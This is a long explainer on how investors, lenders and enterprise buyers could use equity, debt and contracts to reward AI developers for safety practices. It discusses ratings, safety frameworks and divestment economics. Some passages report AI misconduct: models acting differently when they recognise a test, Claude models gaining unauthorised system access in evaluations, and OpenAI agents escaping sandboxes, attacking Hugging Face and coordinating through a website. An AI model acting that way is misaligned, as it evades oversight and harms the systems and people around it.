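# How investors and enterprise buyers could use purchasing power to reward responsible AI developers

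## How could money reward a responsible AI developer?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their models run on very large numbers of specialised chips, which they pay for with money from investors, lenders and business customers. Whoever supplies money can usually attach terms to it, and some of those terms could concern safety. For example, investors and lenders could offer cheaper capital to a developer that tests its models thoroughly, and business customers could refuse contracts to one that conceals its accidents.

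Most work on governing AI deals with regulation and international agreements. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for adding financial incentives, but does not claim that market forces alone can protect society. There is little direct evidence about AI, and much of the evidence for or against the idea comes from other industries, such as oil, property and defence.

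### Equity, debt and sales

Money reaches a developer through three channels. One is equity, in which an investor buys part of the company and receives a share of future profits and often a vote, but no promise of repayment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion this way in a private round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Investment funds and large technology companies take part in such rounds, and the general public can buy shares once a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Alongside that listing, chip and cloud companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Google also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes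 it a strategic investor, meaning an investor that is also the company's supplier, customer or distributor.

Debt is money that the developer must repay with interest. Lenders seldom vote, but they write promises into the loan agreement and gain rights if the borrower breaks them. Anthropic's own debt was small at the end of September 2026, consisting of $6.2 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) issued to Amazon, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Much more of the borrowing that supports Anthropic takes place outside the company. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom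 and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders could therefore have influence over a developer even if it borrows little from them directly.

Sales are the remaining way for money to reward a developer. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026), so a customer who cuts back reduces revenue almost at once.

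The balance between investors and customers as sources of money is shifting. Anthropic raised $141.1 billion from investors between its founding in 2021 and September 2026. By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. At that rate, customers would pay Anthropic as much in about 21 months as investors did over five years, which makes customers look like a more promising source of pressure than they were a year earlier.

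### Exit, voice and conditional money

An investor or customer who dislikes how a developer behaves can exit, which means refusing to invest or buy, selling shares, or ending a contract. For example, a hospital group might move its business to a rival after a developer hides a security breach.

Voice means staying with a developer and pressing it to change through votes, talks or contract rights. For example, a pension fund can keep its shares and vote for a resolution to ask the developer to disclose its accidents.

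Conditional money is capital or a contract that the provider grants, prices or continues based on whether the developer meets stated conditions. For example, a bank might lend at 9% a year but charge 10% if the developer releases a model that no outside organisation has tested. The developer knows in advance what that choice will cost, whereas it can only guess the cost when a shareholder threatens to sell.

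Similar contracts already exist, so lawyers and lenders know how to tie a developer's money to its conduct, though the publicly known conditions are commercial. UA.News reports that under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The 9% interest rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

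The Broadcom terms also discourage caution. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion and then missed the revenue conditions because it had held back a model, the extra four percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion a year. Clauses like this one would counteract a funder's attempt to reward delay.

### What "responsible" means here

The discussion below focuses on five practices: testing models before release, keeping them secure, disclosing incidents, allowing outside evaluation, and being willing to delay or withhold a model. None of them guarantees a safe product, but an investor or buyer could ask about each.

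Testing before release means looking for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, while the developer can still act on the result. One limit of testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic gave this warning in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Security means preventing theft of the model and misuse by customers, and containing the model itself. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Such disclosure is an example of the third practice, which is awkward to reward because a funder who simply punished reported accidents would teach developers to report fewer.

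Outside evaluation means that an organisation other than the developer examines the model or the company's procedures. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It has promised less about slowing its own progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Willingness to delay is the hardest practice to define in writing. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and committed not to release a model that it found too risky until adequate protections were in place. But these documents change. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus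 4 under its third level of protection without first defining the fourth level as fully as it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did define thresholds for the fourth level. Whichever side is right, a contract that merely requires a developer to follow "its safety framework" lets the developer change the condition by revising the framework.

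### Why delay is expensive

Testing and outside evaluation require spending on salaries and some computing time. Delay can cost far more, for reasons that Anthropic's prospectus makes unusually clear.

Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, totalled $900.9 billion in the prospectus of 10 November, up from $895.4 billion in the amended version of 2 November. Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and about $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, and it owes several of the largest sums "regardless of actual usage".

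The first year's payments average $5.9 billion a month, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged just under $5.7 billion a month. If the company delayed a finished model for three months to study a worrying test result, it would still owe nearly $18 billion for those months and would earn less than planned from the chips it had reserved.

Old models also lose their value quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. A three-month pause could use up most of that lead. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors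 without similar constraints.

Anthropic has some financial room to delay. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of commitments at the first year's rate even with no revenue. But its scheduled commitments rise to an average of roughly $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. On these figures, Anthropic appears able to afford one delay, but repeated delays would threaten the growth its plan depends on. Google faces less pressure because it can fall back on advertising, whereas Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI.

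### What a self-interested investor rewards

Tomei and colleagues describe four mechanisms through which money could favour safer developers. Insurance puts a price on risk, and owners of commercial buildings have fitted new roofs to lower their premiums. Auditing gives outsiders facts they can trust. The video-call company Zoom, for example, brought in two security firms after its weak encryption drew criticism during the COVID-19 pandemic. Through procurement, a large buyer sets standards that suppliers must meet to sell to it, as the US Department of Defense does with cybersecurity. Due diligence is the examination investors carry out before they commit money. Of the channels above, due diligence governs equity and debt and procurement governs sales, while audits and insurance premiums supply information to both.

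To show how risk enters an investor's decision, the paper uses a formula for risk-adjusted value (RAV):

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here X is the investor's financial return. E(X) is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average, and λ is how much the investor dislikes the spread.

In this invented example, an investor can fund one of two projects at the same price. The hasty project releases its model at once and earns a profit of either $50 million or $10 million, with equal odds. The careful project spends months on testing and earns either $32 million or $16 million, also with equal odds. A bold investor, with λ at 0.25, values the hasty project at 30 − 0.25 × 20 = $25 million and the careful one at 24 − 0.25 × 8 = $22 million. A cautious investor, with λ at 0.75, prefers the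 careful project.

| Invented figures, in $ million | Hasty project | Careful project |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, E(X) | 30 | 24 |
| Spread, σ(X) | 20 | 8 |
| Value to the cautious investor (λ = 0.75) | 15 | 18 |
| Value to the bold investor (λ = 0.25) | 25 | 22 |
| Average harm to outsiders | 20 | 2 |
| Value to the bold investor, with that harm present | 25 | 22 |
| Bold investor's value minus the harm | 5 | 20 |

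Self-interest can thus reward safety, provided that safety narrows the investor's own range of outcomes and the investor minds the range. Tomei and colleagues suspect that investors mind it too little in a boom, when λ is low. They add that λ depends on information asymmetry, meaning how much less investors know than the developer does:

λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI)

I is the size of the information gap, λ₀ is the investor's λ when there is no gap, and s determines whether ignorance makes investors timid or reckless. An investor with λ₀ at 0.5 values both invented projects at $20 million. With I = 1 and s at −0.5, λ falls to about 0.30 and the investor values the hasty project $2.4 million above the careful one. With s at +0.5, λ rises to about 0.82 and the careful project is valued $3.9 million higher. These values of s are illustrative, and the paper does not measure which sign describes real AI investors,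 so the formula cannot settle whether better disclosure would move money towards careful projects or away from them.

The hasty project might also harm other people. If it carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $2 billion, and testing cuts that chance to 0.1%, the average harm is $20 million for the hasty project and $2 million for the careful one. If nobody can make the investor or the developer pay for the harm, E(X) and σ(X) do not change. The bold investor still prefers the hasty project by $3 million, although it leaves everyone as a group $15 million worse off than the careful one would. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out externalities unless someone explicitly includes them.

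Liability law can make investors count some of the harm a company does to others. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion. The paper treats the case as evidence for the power of investor due diligence. It seems at least as good as evidence for liability, since investors had a strong reason to care about damage to other people's coasts once BP had to pay for it. But liability is limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Self-interested investors therefore have the least reason to count the worst harms. Anthropic has itself warned that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable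 Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Attaching a condition to the money can close part of the gap. Suppose a large customer offers a contract worth an extra $4 million in profit, but only to a developer that waits for outside tests. The careful project's average profit rises to $28 million, its spread stays at $8 million, and the bold investor now values it at $26 million, compared with $25 million for the hasty one. Any extra profit above $3 million would have changed the investor's choice and prevented $18 million of average harm. But the customer pays for this, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so the customer needs its own reason to make the offer. It also needs a way to tell the careful project from the hasty one.

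## How can an investor or buyer tell which developer is responsible?

Customers can pay extra for a developer's care only if they can recognise it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, analyses what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Its example is used cars, whose sellers know far more about the faults than buyers do.

Suppose a hospital group would pay $12 million a year for a model from a careful developer and $8 million for one from a careless developer. Being careful costs the developer an extra $3 million a year. If the hospital group can tell the two apart, the careful developer keeps $9 million after that cost and the careless one keeps $8 million, so being careful is more profitable. If it can't, and half of all developers are careful, it offers everyone the average of $10 million. The careful developer then keeps $7 million and the careless one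 keeps $10 million. This gives developers a reason to cut back on care, and as the hospital group comes to expect less, its offer falls to $8 million. The market then loses care that was worth $4 million a year to the hospital group and cost only $3 million to provide.

A signal can prevent this if a careless developer cannot copy it cheaply. In this example, a developer gains up to $4 million a year by passing for careful. If a careless developer could get a certificate for $500,000 by writing some documents, every developer would soon have one and the hospital group would learn nothing from it. The certificate would stay informative if a developer could get it only by changing how it works or by spending more than $4 million on pretending. Most signals available today fall well short of that standard.

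### What developers publish about themselves

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through. It is the most specific evidence available because it covers the model the customer will use, but it is the developer's own account. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies usually publish tests of risk but seldom explain them well enough for outsiders to repeat them. None of the 13 companies examined adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions can look better than it is.

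Safety frameworks cover future models as well, which suits an investor whose money is tied up for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. But a developer can ignore its own framework. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*).

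### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these frameworks. They scored all twelve on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores between 0%, for no mention, and 100% on each criterion, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

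Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low and the standard is demanding, but a framework that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 51%. For an investor or buyer who wants to tie money to a framework, the scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

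The scores have limits. A developer could earn marks for having a threshold and still set it too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which finished third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they write. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a questionnaire to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. The experts could weight the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The overall score is the simple average of the six area scores, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0.

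Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last with 0.33. No developer scored above a D+ in the area covering extreme risks from future systems.

An investor who writes an overall safety grade into a loan or share agreement takes a risk, because a small change in the score can change the grade. OpenAI received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in December 2025 and a C in July 2026, although its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. One reviewer marking it a full letter lower in two of the six areas would have lowered the score by more than that. The grade also covers things some investors would leave out, such as whether the company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A funder that cares mainly about testing would do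 better to use the risk assessment grade alone, on which OpenAI leads Anthropic.

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues, several of them Stanford researchers, measures only how much a company discloses. Its 100 indicators include training data sources, water use, risk tests and whistleblower protection. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was 40.69. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers rewrote many of the indicators after that, so a harder test may explain part of the fall.

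A company could earn points by publishing poor results, so a high score on the index does not mean its models are safe. The scores are still useful for understanding companies' incentives. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest, perhaps because their customers ask more questions, although the pattern alone does not prove this.

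### Certificates, tests and conduct during training

Enterprise buyers more often ask for certificates than for ratings. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its own work. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over matters such as privacy and availability. The stronger version covers how the controls worked over several months, while the weaker one describes them on a single date.

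These documents are evidence about a management process. They can reassure a hospital group that its supplier has a procedure for restricting access to patient data, but they do not limit a model's capabilities. In principle, a developer could hold both and still release a dangerous model if it had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. AIUC-1, a newer standard, adds tests of AI agents themselves and links them to insurance.

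Evidence about a model has to come from testing that model, and a buyer can require such tests in the contract. The results go out of date when the developer replaces the model. They also don't cover what happened before release, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, outside investigators learned that over several months more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke out of the environments meant to isolate them. In July one agent led an attack on the software platform Hugging Face, and about 700 others followed. These agents were taking part in an evaluation, so a certificate for OpenAI's customer service might not have covered them, and a test of its released products would not have.

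Ratings can also miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Another group of researchers found that a probably separate swarm of OpenAI agents had reached the open internet from May onwards and was using a German website as a message board. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not answer NPR's request for comment. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Its experts were unlikely to have known about the swarm, because they rely on public information and what companies choose to tell them. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has too little information to judge what they spend on protecting their models from theft.

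### Do companies do what they promised?

In July 2023 seven companies made the US government the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and nine more signed later. The commitments include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

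In the peer-reviewed study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements by discussion.

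OpenAI met 83.3% of the indicators, Anthropic 80.0% and Google 76.7%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, met 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Protection of model weights did much worse, at about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9%, but the scores it gives for individual companies cannot add up to that.)

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. Some high marks are also uninformative, because many of the fourteen companies that received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images had no model that produced either. For a funder, the most useful finding may be that the two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of their 480 initial judgements, largely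 because the commitments were vague. A lender and a borrower with money at stake will probably disagree more often than two researchers on the same team.

### Do the raters agree with each other?

Investors have already met this problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters. The correlation between two raters' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper attributed 56% of the divergence to raters measuring the same quality differently, 38% to raters covering different qualities, and 6% to raters weighting those qualities differently. A company with a poor rating from one firm could therefore often find a better one elsewhere, and the companies that a "high ESG" fund rewarded depended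 on whose data it bought.

The AI ratings look more consistent at first.

| Company | Overall safety, July 2026 (A = 4.0) | Text of safety framework, December 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency, 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% | middle group (average 36) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% | middle group (average 36) |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% | middle group (average 36) |
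| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% | middle group (average 36) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | did not sign | 14 |

The overall safety scores and the framework scores put these five companies in the same order, except that Google and Meta swap places, for a rank correlation of 0.9. But five companies is a small sample, and the two ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted SaferAI's evidence when grading safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts did the scoring.

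The ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta show how the disagreement arises. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 20% and 5%. Meta's framework contains firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also considered factors outside the frameworks, including safety research. Neither rating is wrong, but if an investor offered cheaper financing to "the higher-rated company", the two companies would argue about which rating applied. It seems better to choose a practice to reward and then look for a measure of it, even if this means giving up a single overall score.

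### How long does a commitment last?

Even an accurate rating describes only a developer's past conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in September 2023, is the most important test so far of whether a safety commitment lasts. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

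Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer would let competitors with weaker protections set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. The Future of Life Institute also credits the company with commitments to third-party audits.

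The argument has some force, because a pause by one developer does little good if the others carry on. But any leading developer could make the same argument. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, objected that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

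The rewrite also made the promise harder for an investor to check. Under the old policy, the investor needed to know whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards. Now the investor also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on other companies' unreleased models.

Anthropic's overall score barely changed after its retreat on pausing, going from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though the institute's first recommendation to the company was to reverse that retreat. A pension fund that had tied its investment to either the score or the grade would have had no reason to object to the retreat.

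Anthropic at least made its change publicly. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed specific capability thresholds between the draft and the final version of its framework in August 2025. They note that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. They add that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. An investor that relies on a framework should therefore keep a dated copy and ask for notice of every change.

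### Evidence still to come

Better evidence may come from outside evaluators who work inside the developers. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to embed such evaluators, who would report incidents and track safety practices. He said Anthropic would do so whatever others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. These evaluators might see conduct during training, which could fill the largest gap in the current signals. A careless developer would also find it harder to fool evaluators who work on site.

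The value of an outside review depends heavily on its terms. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. WYSO reports that OpenAI shared limited data, that the investigators called their review brief, and that OpenAI did not involve outsiders in examining how agents had compromised its own infrastructure. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that works on securing advanced AI systems, lists questions that developers still leave unanswered: whether their agents ever hacked outside services, tried to undermine their own safety training, or set themselves up to run without authorisation. An investor could ask any developer these questions today, but would have to trust the reply.

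Embedded evaluators would improve on this if they could choose what to examine and publish without permission. When Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, all twelve frameworks scored zero. If the developer also pays the evaluators and can dismiss them, investors will have trouble telling whether a mild report reflects good practices or the developer's influence.

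The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This would be a real change for some of them, since seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. After the experience with the 2023 commitments, an investor would want to see the auditor's name and report before giving a developer any credit for signing.

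California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. These fines are small compared with the billions that a delay could cost Anthropic. The law may help investors more by allowing a public authority to establish that a developer has broken its promises. California's registry of AI auditors should make auditors easier to find, although being listed does not show that an auditor is independent of its client.

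Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but only from 2028. Since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, an investor who buys shares at the end of 2026 can expect at least two generations of models to be released and replaced before the first audit.

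## Does refusing to invest change what a company does?

An investor who refuses to buy a company's shares hopes to raise its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors to obtain their money. Suppose investors pay $100 for a share they expect to earn $10 a year, a return of 10%. If some of them sell on principle and the price falls to $95, the next buyer can expect a return of about 10.5%. A project that earns 10.2% was worth funding before the sale but isn't afterwards, so the company invests less. It can avoid this by changing its behaviour, and will want to if that costs less than paying the higher return.

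When a university sells its oil shares, somebody else buys them. The oil company has as much cash as before, and its new shareholder probably cares less about the climate than the university did. The company's cost of capital rises only if the new shareholder demands a discount. Economists have therefore concentrated on how large that discount is likely to be.

### How many investors would have to refuse?

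*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models what happens when green investors avoid a polluter's shares. The remaining shareholders each bear more of the company's risk, so they pay less for its shares. The polluter reforms if the lower share price costs it more than reforming would. With inputs the researchers considered realistic, green investors would have to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed. Evidence at the time suggested they controlled at most 10%.

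Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are more pessimistic. They divide the stock market into clean and dirty companies and suppose that some investors hold only the clean ones. The dirty companies' cost of capital then rises, relative to that of the clean ones, by approximately:

MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of safe assets, which the researchers put at 6% a year. V_D is the dirty companies' share of the market's value (27%), and γ is the share of wealth whose owners refuse to hold dirty companies' shares (2%). ρ is the correlation between the returns on clean and dirty shares (0.93). The result is about 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a dirty company that used to pay investors 10% would now pay 10.0044%.

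The table applies the same formula to larger groups of abstainers.

| Share of wealth that refuses dirty companies | Rise in their cost of capital (basis points) | Extra cost per year on $10 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | $0.4 million |
| 10% | 2.4 | $2.4 million |
| 20% | 5.5 | $5.5 million |
| 50% | 22 | $22 million |
| 80% | 88 | $88 million |

The effect is small mainly because a large basket of dirty shares behaves much like a large basket of clean ones, so some investors will hold more of the dirty ones "for almost no inducement", as van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton. Some industry groups put the share of responsible investors as high as 33%, but Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that even this raises companies' cost of capital by only 10.6 basis points. They conclude that abstainers would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Heinkel and colleagues'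 figure of 20% is lower partly because it is the share at which the first polluter reforms, and a company that can reform cheaply needs little pressure.

Share prices support the low estimates. Berk and van Binsbergen looked at companies that joined or left the FTSE4Good US index between 2002 and 2021. The largest social index fund tracks this index. A company's share price rose by about 0.24% when it joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

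The boycott of South Africa under apartheid was a more prominent test. American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there, and many companies withdrew. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), found little visible effect on the value of the targeted companies or on South Africa's financial markets. Their evidence concerns prices, so it does not rule out other effects, such as embarrassing companies or building support for government sanctions.

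### Selling compared with voting

If selling shares does so little, investors might do better to keep them and vote. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare the two using a 1984 decision by the chemical company DuPont. DuPont could release a toxic substance called PFOA into the Ohio River or burn it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm, but DuPont chose to release it.

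A family with a stake of about 20% would have lost $3.8 million if DuPont had burned the waste, so it would have preferred pollution unless it was willing to give up more than about one cent to benefit other people by a dollar. The researchers stress that this calculation is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost only 19 cents, so almost any concern for other people would have led that investor to vote for burning the waste.

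Selling shares requires much more altruism than voting. If every company faced DuPont's choice, no investor would sell unless some were willing to give up at least four cents to bring others a dollar. A majority vote spreads the cost across all shareholders, including those who voted against. Someone who sells bears the cost alone by giving up the higher return on dirty shares, and less scrupulous investors buy those shares, which undoes part of the effect.

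In the model, a small boycott achieves nothing if cleaning up costs a company more than the extra profit that investors expect from it as a reward for bearing its risk. If the cost is d and the extra profit is P, no company cleans up until the share of investors who divest exceeds 1 − P/d, which is 80% when d is five times P. A clean company must pay for the clean-up out of its profit and still leave its green shareholders some reward for their risk. They therefore cannot pay enough for its shares to make cleaning up worthwhile until the boycott has greatly lowered the share prices of polluting companies.

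Voting does better than selling here partly because of the assumptions that most shareholders care at least a little about others and that the vote binds the company. If most shareholders are entirely selfish, selling does at least as well as voting, although neither produces the best outcome. Unequal voting rights, which Anthropic has, can also mean that a company doesn't do what most of its shareholders want.

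Broccardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to customers. A campaigner with limited time will often do better to persuade customers than investors if a company's product is harder to replace than its shares. Employees can also boycott a company, which then has to pay higher wages. This may matter for AI, where experienced researchers are probably harder to replace than shareholders.

### Paying a company to be careful

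Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, assume that investors who care only about profit will fund anything profitable, in any amount. Under that assumption, refusing to invest has no effect, so they ask what a responsible fund could achieve by investing.

In the earlier invented example, the hasty AI project earns $6 million more on average than the careful one but causes $18 million more harm to outsiders. A responsible fund can change the developer's choice by giving up slightly more than $6 million. For example, it could lend at a low interest rate on condition that the developer runs the tests.

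Oehmke and Opp find that a fund will change what companies do only if its rules tell it to count the harm that would have occurred without its money. Many funds count only the harm caused by the companies they own. They can most easily improve that figure by buying companies that were already careful, which costs them nothing but doesn't change how any company behaves. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) adds that picking companies with good records is also likely to be cheaper than pressing companies to change, and that funds may lack the staff and expertise to do so.

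A fund that wants to have an effect should therefore rank investments by how much harm each dollar prevents. A developer with poor security but a willingness to improve could rank above one whose security is already excellent. Berk and van Binsbergen agree that investors have more effect by funding valuable projects that would otherwise lose money than by refusing to fund profitable ones.

The fund's money makes the most difference when a company wants to be careful but cannot raise enough capital to do so at the scale it wants. A young developer with a safer but more expensive method might be in this position, but Anthropic is not, since Mint reports that it has about $250 billion after its share offering.

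The fund also needs backers who will accept a lower return. Everyone benefits when it prevents harm, whether or not they contributed, so purely self-interested people would leave others to pay. Oehmke and Opp see this as a reason for governments to own such funds. They also cite evidence that many people like to feel they have done their part, which would make it easier to raise private money.

### Holding the best company in a bad industry

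In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier study "tilting", in which an investor avoids most of a harmful industry but holds the companies that behave best. Their example is a fossil fuel company that starts investing in renewable energy. An investor who excludes all fossil fuel companies gives this one no reason to improve, because it will be excluded either way. An investor who tilts would buy its shares, which raises their price and rewards the managers.

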